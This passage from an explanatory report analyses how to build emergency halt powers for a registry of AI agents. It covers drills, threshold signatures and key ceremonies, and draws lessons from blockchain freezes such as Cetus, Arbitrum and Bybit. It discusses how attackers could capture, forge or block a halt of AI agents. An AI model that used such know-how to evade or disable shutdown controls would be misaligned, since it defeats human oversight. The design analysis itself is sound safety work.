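An operator can redesign the halt to make a fast one safer or a staged one less harmful. Rehearsals reduce *p* by revealing faults before an emergency. As a rule of thumb, if a command works in all of *n* independent drills, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one order in 100 is faulty therefore takes about 300 successful drills. That would take 25 years with monthly drills, or ten months with daily ones. The registry could automate small daily drills that stop a few volunteers' agents for a minute. It would also need some drills under heavy load, or it could repeat the mistake of Microsoft's laboratories.

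Drills can cause outages too. The news site UC Today attributed Workday's November failure to a backup test. Stokel-Walker recommends rehearsing the recovery as well as the failure, since companies rarely practice restarting servers while users are waiting to reconnect.

The registry can also stop the most harmful agents first instead of a random sample. If the worst 5% of agents do 90% of the damage, stopping them immediately leaves only 10% of the damage to continue while the registry checks the signal's effects. But these agents may differ technically from the rest, so a successful first stage is weaker evidence that the signal is safe for the others than success on a random sample would be.

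A reversible pause reduces *L*. If the registry blocks an agent's requests but keeps its memory, credentials and unfinished work, a mistake might cost $200 instead of $5,000. The registry can then pause agents at once and stage only the deletion of their data. The table applies the rule to these designs and to a shorter first stage, using the values from the first example unless a row gives different ones.

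| Design | Agent's harm per hour | Staging saves | Delay costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original halt | $10 | $44.55 | $20 | stage |
| Reversible pause | $10 | $1.78 | $20 | send at once |
| Original halt | $100 | $44.55 | $200 | send at once |
| Worst 5% of agents first | $100 | $42.75 | $20 | stage |
| 15-minute delay that reveals half of faults | $100 | $24.75 | $25 | about equal |

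Automatic expiry limits how long a mistaken halt lasts if nobody notices it or the halt authority goes offline. A halt might end after one hour unless someone renews it. But a harmful agent could then resume because a renewal fails. If one renewal in 100 fails, a halt that must last 24 hours has about a 21% chance of lapsing with hourly renewals, but only 3% with renewals every six hours. The registry could let one person order the halt and require a second to approve each renewal, so that the second approval doesn't delay the initial halt.

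Local stops avoid the global channel. A bank can block a suspicious agent from its own accounts, and if the bank is wrong, the agent can still work elsewhere. Local blocks also give the registry more time to stage its own order. But each bank sees only its own activity, so an agent that steals a small amount from each of 500 banks may look harmless to all of them. The registry, with complaints from several banks, can recognize the pattern. It could warn every bank immediately and let each decide whether to block the agent while the formal halt goes through its stages. A forged warning could still persuade many banks to block the same innocent agent, so banks would need to check who sent it.

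## Splitting halt authority with threshold signatures and key ceremonies

If the registry of one million AI agents signs its orders with a single key, anyone who steals the key can halt every agent, and losing the key leaves the registry unable to halt any. Splitting the key among several people and requiring a minimum number of them to take part in signing reduces both risks. Two-person approval in an administrative console has a similar purpose, but an intruder who controls the console's software can skip the approval because the software enforces it. With a split key, an intruder who controls too few shares cannot produce a valid signature.

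### Dividing a secret into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret number among *n* people so that any *k* of them can recover it and any *k* − 1 learn nothing about it. For *k* = 2, the method works because two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random line that has the value 7 at *x* = 0, such as 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder its value at a different point. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11:

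- holder 1 receives 7 + 3 = 10;
- holder 2 receives 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2;
- holder 3 receives 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.

Holders 1 and 3 can recover the secret together. From *x* = 1 to *x* = 3, the value goes from 10 to 5, a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11. The line therefore rises by 3 per step, so the secret, its value at *x* = 0, is 10 − 3 = 7. Holder 1 alone can't narrow the secret down, because each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one line through that holder's point.

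A higher threshold replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to determine, such as a parabola when three holders are required. The method is far more practical than physical locks. Shamir cites a puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet. This would take 462 padlocks and 252 keys per scientist, while secret sharing requires each scientist to keep only one number.

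A shared secret is vulnerable when its holders combine their shares to use it. Shamir imagined a company whose executives sign checks by inserting any three of their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the check and destroys the key. The whole key exists for a moment, and anyone who has tampered with the machine can copy it and then sign without the executives. A registry that rebuilt its key this way would expose it during an emergency, when staff have the least time to inspect the machine.

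### Signing without rebuilding the key

With a threshold signature, *k* holders sign together without ever bringing their shares into one place. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one such method, also known as RFC 9591. It produces a Schnorr signature, a common type in which the signer calculates

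*z* = *r* + *cs*.

Here *s* is the secret key, *r* is a random number that hides it, and *c* is a challenge calculated from the message and some public values. FROST splits this calculation among the holders. A coordinator, which needs no secrets, passes messages between them:

1. In the first round, each participating holder picks two secret random numbers and sends the coordinator a commitment to each. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it.
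2. In the second round, the coordinator sends every holder the message and the full set of commitments. Each holder checks them and calculates a signature share from the message, the commitments, the holder's random numbers and the holder's share of the key.
3. The coordinator adds the signature shares together and checks the result before publishing it.

The earlier example shows why adding the shares works. When holders 1 and 3 take part, their key shares of 10 and 5 are multiplied by 7 and 5. The sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves the secret, 7, as the remainder after division by 11. Suppose the challenge is 2 and the combined random numbers are 4 for holder 1 and 9 for holder 3. Holder 1 sends 4 + 2 × 7 × 10 = 144, which leaves 1, and holder 3 sends 9 + 2 × 5 × 5 = 59, which leaves 4. These add up to 5. A single signer with the whole key and the random number 13 would get 13 + 2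 × 7 = 27, which also leaves 5. The holders have therefore produced the same signature without anyone calculating the key. Real keys use numbers with about 76 digits, which are too large to guess.

Each holder must use new random numbers for every signature, because reusing them can let an attacker work out the key. The protocol doesn't specify how the holders get their shares. A trusted dealer can create and divide the key, but then has the whole key and must delete it. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so it never exists in one place.

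A registry could get a similar result by giving each holder a separate key and telling banks to accept an order with any three valid signatures. This is simpler, the holders can sign at different times, and the signatures identify who approved the order. But every bank needs an up-to-date list of the holders and has to count the signatures correctly. With FROST, a bank checks one ordinary signature against one public key, and the registry can replace a holder without telling the bank. The signature doesn't reveal who took part, so the registry needs its own record to hold anyone accountable.

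Neither method helps if the holders approve the wrong order. Connolly and colleagues recommend that holders check each message before signing it, but a careful holder can still be deceived if the screen shows false information.

### How many holders should have to agree

Suppose five people hold shares. An attacker controls each one with probability 5%, and each is reachable in time during an emergency with probability 80%, all independently. If *p* is the probability for one holder, the probability that at least *k* of *n* are in the same state is

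Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders from *n*. The table applies this formula to each possible threshold.

| Holders who must sign | Emergencies halted in time | Chance that an attacker can order a halt | Refusals that block a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% | 4 |
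| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% | 1 |

The best threshold depends on the costs of a missed halt and a false one. Suppose there is one emergency a year, the attacker's chance in the table is annual, and an attacker who can order a halt always does. If a missed halt costs $10 million and a false one costs $100 million, three of five is best, with an average loss of about $0.7 million a year, compared with $2.3 million for two of five and $2.6 million for four of five. If a missed halt also costs $100 million, two of five is best, with an average loss of $2.9 million a year, compared with $5.9 million for three of five.

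The registry can also improve both figures by adding two holders and requiring four of the seven to sign, which would halt 96.7% of emergencies in time and reduce the attacker's chance to 0.02%. Paying holders to be on call would improve speed even more. If each of five holders were reachable 95% of the time, requiring three to sign would halt 99.9% of emergencies in time without increasing the risk of capture.

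These figures assume the holders fail independently. If all five use the same signing software and there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw that compromises every copy, the risk with three of five rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Raising the threshold to four lowers the risk only to about 1.0%, because the flaw gives the attacker all five shares.

If three of the five key holders work for one company, a manager there can put pressure on all three. If three live in one country, its government can order them to sign or forbid them to. Holders in one time zone may all be asleep when an emergency begins. A registry should therefore choose holders with different employers, countries and time zones, even if that makes them harder to coordinate.

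### The ceremony behind the internet's root key

The internet's name directory, DNS, depends on a key that several people control jointly. An extension called DNSSEC lets computers check signatures on DNS answers, and the chain of signatures leads back to this single root key. Computers that check signatures reject answers that fail, so losing or misusing the root key could make websites unreachable for many people.

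IANA, which coordinates important parts of the internet's addressing system, uses the root key in key ceremonies, which are scripted and witnessed procedures for creating or using a critical key. There are usually four a year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. At each one, participants use the root key to sign the working keys that will protect the root of DNS for three months. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) lists roles including a ceremony administrator, controllers for the safes, internal and external witnesses, and crypto officers.

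Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), any three of seven crypto officers must take part. They must come from separate organizations and have no affiliation with IANA's operator, with its parent organization ICANN, or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. A routine ceremony goes roughly as follows:

1. Staff open two safes. One contains the hardware modules that store the key, and the other contains the officers' safe deposit boxes.
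2. At least three officers unlock their boxes and take out smartcards.
3. The officers insert their cards into a module one at a time, which activates it, and stay in the room while it is active.
4. The module signs the working keys.
5. Staff seal the cards and equipment in numbered bags that reveal tampering, and return them to the safes.

Participants check each step, and IANA publishes the script and streams the ceremony live. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which anyone can read in the policy, so the security comes from the boxes, safes and witnesses.

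Each module contains the whole root key and the cards only activate it, so a thief who could extract the key from a module would not need the officers. IANA does use secret sharing for recovery, dividing the key that protects the backups among seven holders. Any five can rebuild it, and each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

The two thresholds suit their purposes. If these holders were as likely to be available, and as likely to be compromised, as the registry's, at least three of the seven would be available 99.5% of the time, and an attacker would control at least three with probability 0.38%. For five of seven, the figures are 85% and 0.0006%. A recovery can usually wait for another holder to answer, so it can use the higher threshold.

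### What went wrong in 2020

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key signing key ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff found a fault in one of the safes during routine maintenance, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). Part of the lock would not retract, so the safe stayed shut, according to Schneier's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020). People who had already flown in had to wait. Repairs began on Friday 14 February. By the next day, workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock, and IANA rescheduled the ceremony for midnight UTC that night, according to Davies's *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020).

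The delay of about three days did not interrupt DNSSEC, because IANA signs the working keys well before anyone needs them. IANA also had a complete replica facility in Culpeper, Virginia. A registry trying to stop 50,000 agents from stealing money would not have that spare time. IANA's policy only requires it to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is reasonable for planned signatures but too slow for an emergency halt.

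Two months later the pandemic kept many officers away at once. IANA held the ceremony on 23 April with as few people in the room as possible. Four of the outside representatives sent in their safe deposit keys, and staff acted in their place, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. The Register (2020) reported that the organizers had also considered drilling into three of the boxes. The ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when the next normal one could be held.

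This was a sensible response, and the representatives had agreed to it, but it temporarily gave IANA's own staff the power that the rules are meant to deny them. Because the boxes can be drilled, staff can also open them without the officers' consent, though they would have to do so in front of witnesses, which protects the key. A split key gives stronger protection because drilling cannot replace a missing share, but it would also have left IANA unable to sign if too few holders could take part.

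If three holders signed an order in advance to stop every agent and locked it in a safe until it was needed, anyone who opened the safe could use the order alone, which would undo the protection of the threshold. IANA's stored signatures are less dangerous because they only approve particular working keys for particular dates. A registry could similarly limit the danger by having holders sign a new emergency order each week that expires after seven days and pauses only one group of agents.

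### Different thresholds for different powers

A registry does not have to use the same threshold for every order. The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates safely, divides signing into four main roles:

- root keys determine which keys the other roles may use and how many must sign;
- targets keys approve the files that users may install;
- snapshot keys confirm which versions of the approved lists belong together;
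- timestamp keys confirm which snapshot is the latest.

Each role can have its own threshold. An operator might require three of five root keys and store them offline, because whoever controls them can change everything else. A single timestamp key can sit on a server that signs automatically every few hours. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can't make users install a malicious file, but can temporarily hide new updates from them. If an attacker blocks new timestamps instead, the last one expires and users' software can detect the problem. The framework counts separate signatures and does not need a method like FROST.

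The same division would suit the registry, because a thief who hides its latest status list can cause a missed halt. The table shows one possible arrangement for five holders, with the cap of 1,000 agents per order.

| Order | Who must sign | What an attacker with those keys could do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the status list is current | one automatic key | hide new halts for a while |
| Pause up to 1,000 agents | any one holder | disable agents in small groups |
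| Pause any number of agents | any two holders | disable all one million |
| Restart agents | any three holders | restart harmful agents |
| Replace a holder | any three holders | take over the registry |

Restarting an agent should usually require a higher threshold than pausing it. The registry may have only minutes to stop a theft, but confirming that an agent is safe can take hours. If the same two holders could do both, a thief who controlled them could restart any agent that the registry had rightly stopped.

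Setting the restart threshold too high creates another danger. Suppose *h* holders can order a halt and *r* can order a restart. An attacker who controls exactly *h* of the *n* holders can halt every agent and then refuse to sign the restart. The other *n* − *h* holders can reverse the halt only if there are at least *r* of them, so the registry needs

*h* + *r* ≤ *n*.

With five holders, requiring two shares to halt and three to restart satisfies this rule. Requiring three for each does not, because an attacker with three shares would leave only two honest holders, too few to halt the system.

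Even with two and three, all three honest holders have to take part in the restart. If each has an 80% chance of being reachable, they can restart the agents immediately only 51% of the time. If each has a 99% chance of being reachable within a day, they can restart the agents within a day 97% of the time. A hospital may not be able to wait that long, so the registry might allow two holders to restart a short list of critical agents. The attacker's two holders could misuse that exception to restart a critical agent after a justified halt, but they could not restart the other agents.

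The honest holders also have to remove the attacker's shares, or the attacker can order another halt. The threshold for replacing a holder in the table is therefore also three. If it were four, the two dishonest holders could block their own removal.

### Replacing holders and keys

Share holders sometimes need to be replaced because they leave their jobs, lose their shares or die. Between November 2023 and November 2025, IANA replaced five crypto officers across its two sites. A registry that uses secret sharing can replace a holder without changing the key. Shamir's method is to draw a new random curve with the same value at *x* = 0, which is the key, and give each holder a new share.

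In the earlier example, the line 7 + 5*x* would give the three holders 1, 6 and 0 in place of 10, 2 and 5. A thief who had stolen holder 1's old share and later stole holder 3's new one would calculate the secret as 4 instead of 7. Replacing shares regularly therefore forces a thief to steal enough of them before the next change. But the holders must delete their old shares, because any two old shares still reveal the secret.

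If an attacker may already have enough shares, the registry has to replace the key itself, and every service must learn the new public key. This can be slow. IANA created the current root key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, but did not start signing with it until 11 October 2026. According to ICANN, computers that update their trusted keys automatically must see a new root key for 30 days before accepting it, and more than 95% of those sending data had accepted the new one before the change. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain name registry, reports that ICANN completed the change as planned but was assessing reports that it had affected some systems. IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

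A stolen halt key needs replacing within hours, though a planned replacement can take years. The registry could prepare by giving every bank and email provider a second public key and leaving its shares unused. After a theft, the holders of those shares would sign a message cancelling the stolen key. The spare shares should be kept by different people and on different equipment from the first key's shares, or the same break-in might expose both keys.

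### When a holder refuses to sign

One purpose of dividing authority is to let holders refuse a halt order they think is mistaken. Shamir observed that his scheme can give "any sufficiently large minority the power to block" an action. If three of five holders must approve a halt, any three can block it by refusing. This protection is weaker if the requester can approach holders one by one until three agree, since the other two may never learn of the request. The registry could prevent this by sending every request to all five holders and recording their reasons for refusing.

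A refusal also delays a justified halt. Once the coordinator has chosen three holders for a FROST signature, the attempt fails if any of them sends a false signature share or stops responding. The coordinator can identify who sent a false share and use a time limit to detect silence, then try again with someone else. Connolly and colleagues point to ROAST, an additional protocol that lets signing succeed despite such holders, as long as enough honest ones remain.

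The law may not recognize a key holder's right to refuse. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order would face daily penalties. If it had given three of its five key shares to independent organizations abroad, it might be unable to comply without their help. It could keep enough shares to act alone, but then its executives or an intruder could order a halt without anyone else's consent. Lawmakers who wanted independent holders would have to specify whether the holders must obey the government and what happens to the company if they don't.

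### Standards and AI shutdown keys

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is collecting threshold methods for public analysis. NIST reports that research teams had submitted 60 preliminary proposals in three rounds by October 2026, including one for FROST. In the next phase, teams must submit a full specification, working code and test results, though NIST had not yet confirmed the deadlines. Brandao and Peralta (2026) explain in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* that the work will lead to a report that may recommend further steps. The work will not by itself produce a standard that a regulator could require AI companies to follow.

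A large enough quantum computer could break FROST by calculating the Schnorr private key from the public key, which would let an attacker sign without any of the key holders. At least three teams have proposed threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist such computers. This protection matters most for equipment that will rely on the same public key for decades, such as an electricity meter or an industrial robot.

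Threshold signatures could also reduce the danger in the Center for a New American Security's proposal for AI chips that run only with a valid authorization. Five licensing bodies in different countries could hold shares of the signing key, instead of one body holding the whole key. Each month, a chip might need a license signed by any three of them.

Here the holders stop a system by declining to sign, which reverses the effect of the threshold. Any three bodies can halt a chip by refusing, and an attacker who controls three can keep a harmful system running. An unreachable body also counts as refusing. If each body were available for a renewal with probability 80%, about 6% of renewals would fail, and chips would stop by mistake about once every 17 months. At 99%, only about one renewal in 100,000 would fail, unless an event such as a war or a network outage cut off several bodies at once.

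## Emergency pause powers on blockchains

Blockchain networks have tested ways of dividing the authority to halt a system, with real money at stake. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep, so no single operator can alter it. Its inventors wanted to avoid central control, yet many networks have added emergency powers. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 networks in which 16 could freeze users' funds and another 19 could gain that ability with minor changes. Blockchains also publicly record and timestamp much of what happens in an emergency. *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) notes that security researchers had never had such open data on million-dollar incidents.

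Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that run when someone sends them a transaction. Some have a pause function, which lets certain key holders block some or all of the program's operations. Validators are the computers that approve new transactions, usually with votes weighted by stake, the currency that they and their backers have deposited. A multi-signature wallet releases money only when a minimum number of key holders sign.

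### Bitcoin's alert key and Parity's kill function

Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, hastily added an alert system in August 2010 after a serious bug. Anyone with its secret key could send a warning to people running the Bitcoin software. One developer soon wanted to use the key to control transaction fees as well, according to CoinDesk's *A Long-Secret Bitcoin Key Is About to Be Revealed*. Developers also worried that a false message could cause panic.

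By 2016 nobody knew how many copies of Bitcoin's alert key existed. Bitcoin Wiki's *Alert system* reports fears that a key holder might send political messages, and that Japanese police might have taken a copy from Mark Karpelès, the former head of a failed bitcoin exchange. The developers removed the system from new software. In January 2017 they broadcast a final alert that no later one could override, and in July 2018 they published the key. They explained on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist that a signature anyone can make is worthless. A registry of AI agents could retire a stolen halt key in the same way, but only after every service had stopped accepting it, because otherwise anyone could use the published key to halt the agents.

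Parity Technologies made multi-signature wallets for the Ethereum blockchain. The wallets all relied on code in one shared library contract. The library had a function that let its owner destroy it, but it had no owner because Parity had never run its setup function. In August 2017, according to the law firm Proskauer, a user recommended running the setup function, but Parity left the change for a later update.

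On 6 November a user called devops199 ran the setup function, became the library's owner and destroyed it. This blocked 513,774 ether in 587 wallets, according to Parity's report, which Sophos quotes. Requiring several signatures did not protect the wallets, because they all depended on the same library. A researcher told Fortune (2017) that only a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's own rules, could unfreeze the ether. Proposals for one stalled because Ethereum's users disagreed. According to Finance Magnates' *Parity*, the company conceded that the freeze would not have happened without the contract's kill function.

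### The Cetus freeze

On 22 May 2025 a thief exploited an arithmetic error to take about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. Cetus shut down its main trading pools 27 minutes after the theft began, according to a timeline from ITC.ua, but by then the thief had taken the money. Sui's validators later froze about $162 million of it by refusing transactions from the thief's addresses. The freeze came an hour and 20 minutes after the theft began, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*, or two hours and 20 minutes after, according to ITC.ua. The thief had already moved about $60 million to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not freeze it.

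Each validator on the Sui blockchain has a file listing addresses to ignore. Validators that together hold more than a third of the stake can block a transaction by refusing to process it, just as licensing bodies could stop an AI chip by declining to sign. Chainflow, which runs a Sui validator, calculated that 19 organizations controlled that much stake.

Validators had trapped the money by refusing transactions, but this could not return it. Sui's developer, Mysten Labs, proposed letting a chosen recovery transaction skip the signature check, then withdrew the idea within hours after a backlash, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*. The Sui Foundation then organized a vote on a similar change, limited to two specified transactions. It excluded its own stake, and validators with 90.9% of the remaining stake voted yes. The money went to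 a wallet that required four of six keys, with Cetus, the Foundation and the auditor OtterSec holding two each.

Critics objected that the validators had frozen the money by informal agreement, without a vote, and that regulators might force them to do it again. The Foundation replied that it could not control validators. But Chainflow pointed out that many of them hold a lot of the Foundation's stake, which gives them a reason to follow its suggestions. Chainflow supported the freeze and the recovery, but thought the vote was rushed because it could end after two days.

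Marc Zeller, who leads governance at the lending service Aave, wrote that Aave would "never deploy on Sui". A network can therefore lose business for having a freezing power, even when nobody is using that power.

### Arbitrum's emergency actions in 2026

Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum. Nine members of its 12-person Security Council can together change its core contracts. On 18 April 2026, a thief robbed Kelp DAO, a service that issues tokens backed by ether, according to DailyCoin's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. The thief took about $292 million. About two days later, the council froze 30,766 ether worth $71.1 million, or 24% of the amount stolen, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

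Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains the method. The council added a function to one of Arbitrum's contracts that let the council send a transaction as if it were the thief. It used the function to move the ether to an address the thief did not control, then restored the original contract. This worked partly because the thief had left the ether on Arbitrum for two days.

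According to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO*, exactly nine members voted in favor, so one more refusal would have left the money with the thief. Most people who replied to the council's announcement approved of the result, but several objected that no published rule limited the power. One pointed out that the council could impersonate any address in the same way.

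*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) recommends restricting such councils to emergencies that can be verified on the blockchain, such as contradictory proofs. That rule would prevent many abuses, but it would probably also have ruled out the Kelp freeze. Arbitrum was working correctly, and the council had to rely on outside evidence, including information from law enforcement, to identify the thief.

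Freezing the ether also exposed it to other claims. On 1 May a US court barred Arbitrum's token holders from moving it. Unchained reported that families with more than $877 million in unpaid judgments against North Korea had asked for the order, arguing that the ether was North Korean property. A week later, 90.96% of votes favored giving the ether to a relief fund for the theft's victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Bankless reported that further voting and waiting would take another 35 days even without the court order.

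The council used its power more narrowly on 2 October. 채 (2026) reported in *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*, a Korean news article, that the council feared attacks that used AI, so it blocked the activation of new contracts built with a tool called Stylus but left existing ones running. If the fear was unfounded, the block needlessly delayed some developers but did not interrupt any working service.

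At the end of October, thieves took $6.43 billion from the exchange Binance. Arbitrum's council froze 8,426 ether and about 75 million ARB, Arbitrum's token, together worth about $30 million a week later, or half a percent of the theft. Tether and Circle, which issue tokens tied to the dollar, can each block an address without asking anyone else, and they did so within an hour. The two companies and the council together froze about 44% of the stolen money, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), and the companies froze far more of it than the council did. They can also use this power for other purposes, as Tether did in January 2026 when it froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

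### The Bybit theft and the limits of several signatures

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit, even though its wallet required several people to sign. The signatures were genuine, but the attackers had tampered with the software that showed the signers what they were approving. The signers' screens displayed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

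Requiring more signers would not have helped much if they had all used the same software. Three officers of a registry could likewise approve an order that appears to halt one agent but names all one million. At least one of them should read the order on a separate device, using another supplier's software to decode the exact message and count the agents it would stop. This would take a minute or two in an emergency, much less time than restarting a million agents.

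### Who may halt and who may restart

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) judges emergency powers by their scope, what triggers them, who holds them, whether their effects are temporary or reversible, and who reviews their use afterwards. The table compares Sui and Arbitrum with an older design from MakerDAO, which issued a dollar-linked token.

| System | Who can halt | Who can undo it |
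|---|---|---|
| Sui's address freeze | validators with more than a third of the stake | the same validators, by no longer refusing |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | nine of 12 members | token holders, by a vote that takes about seven weeks |
| MakerDAO's emergency shutdown (retired) | token holders who together locked a set amount of their tokens | nobody; the system closed and returned users' collateral |

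MakerDAO's design let a minority of token holders shut down the system without winning a vote. This could protect the system if attackers gained a majority, but an attacker who bought enough tokens could also have shut it down permanently. MakerDAO's successor, Sky, has retired the mechanism. Elem and Talmon attribute this to the risk of malicious use and the enormous cost of unwinding the system. They found no major service that had carried out such a shutdown in a crisis.

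On Sui, a group large enough to freeze an address can keep it frozen indefinitely. Arbitrum lets a different group decide on release, which is a better check, but the process is slow. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance asked for its money back on 5 November and estimated that the process would take 49 days. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote passed the minimum of 150 million tokens in December, with 160.6 million in favor.

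An ordinary user whose money the council froze by mistake would find this harder, because submitting a proposal for a binding vote requires the backing of one million ARB, worth about $150,000 in early November. Binance also promised to cover the council members' legal costs without limit, which few users could do.

A vote of token holders can also be less democratic than it sounds, because holders often let delegates vote for them. Madhwal and colleagues examined 52 organizations that vote this way and found that the largest delegate typically controlled 42% of the delegated votes. In about two-thirds of those with usable data, that delegate could meet the minimum turnout alone. This doesn't prove that anyone has abused the power, but an attacker trying to block or force a restart might need to win over very few people.

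The council has promised to let the token holders decide on releasing the frozen money, but may not be technically bound to do so. Because the council can impersonate any address, it could presumably move the money again without a vote.

### How often pauses work

Zhou and colleagues found that 87 of 183 victims of attacks and accidents from 2018 to 2022 could pause their systems. Only 51 did so within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

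Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that an emergency power could have helped in 601. They found 130 cases in which someone used one, and studied in detail 52 of the best documented.

| Who decided | Cases | Typical time to contain the damage | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of key holders | 38 | 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council or committee | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
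| A community vote | 5 | days to weeks | 88% |

The last row makes voting look better than it is because it includes the Cetus recovery, which scored 73%, although Sui's validators had frozen the money before the vote. Median success was only 26% for actions aimed at particular accounts or features, and 10% for those that halted a whole service or network. The narrower actions were also slightly faster, so limiting the scope of a shutdown did not appear to make containment worse.

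In November 2025, a thief exploited a flaw in the exchange Balancer, which had put an expiry date on its power to pause each pool of money. The thief succeeded in pools where that power had expired, while the team contained the loss by pausing pools where it was still active. An expiry date limits how long anyone can misuse a pause, but in some of Balancer's pools the power expired before anyone had discovered the flaw.

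None of this measures false halts. Elem and Talmon estimate the expected cost of an emergency power as

*C* + *p*(*TD* + *B*),

where *C* is the cost of users' lost trust, *p* is the chance of an attack, *T* is the time needed to contain it, *D* is the damage per hour, and *B* is the disruption the halt causes. The formula has no term for a halt when there is no attack. If such a halt has probability *q* and costs *F*, the designer should add *qF*. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of happening each year and a pause would save $50 million. The pause is then worth $1 million a year before counting *C* and *qF*. If a false halt costs $20 million, a 5% annual chance of one cancels the whole benefit.

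Nobody appears to have measured *q* for blockchains. Studies that start from a list of thefts miss most false halts, because a mistaken pause involves no theft. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a $162 million rescue attracts more attention than a pause that came too late or that nobody needed. Madhwal and colleagues say their three cases cannot show how often emergency powers fail.

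Researchers could do better by searching a blockchain for every use of a pause function and checking whether an attack was under way. They would still miss freezes like Sui's, which validators imposed through their own configuration files.
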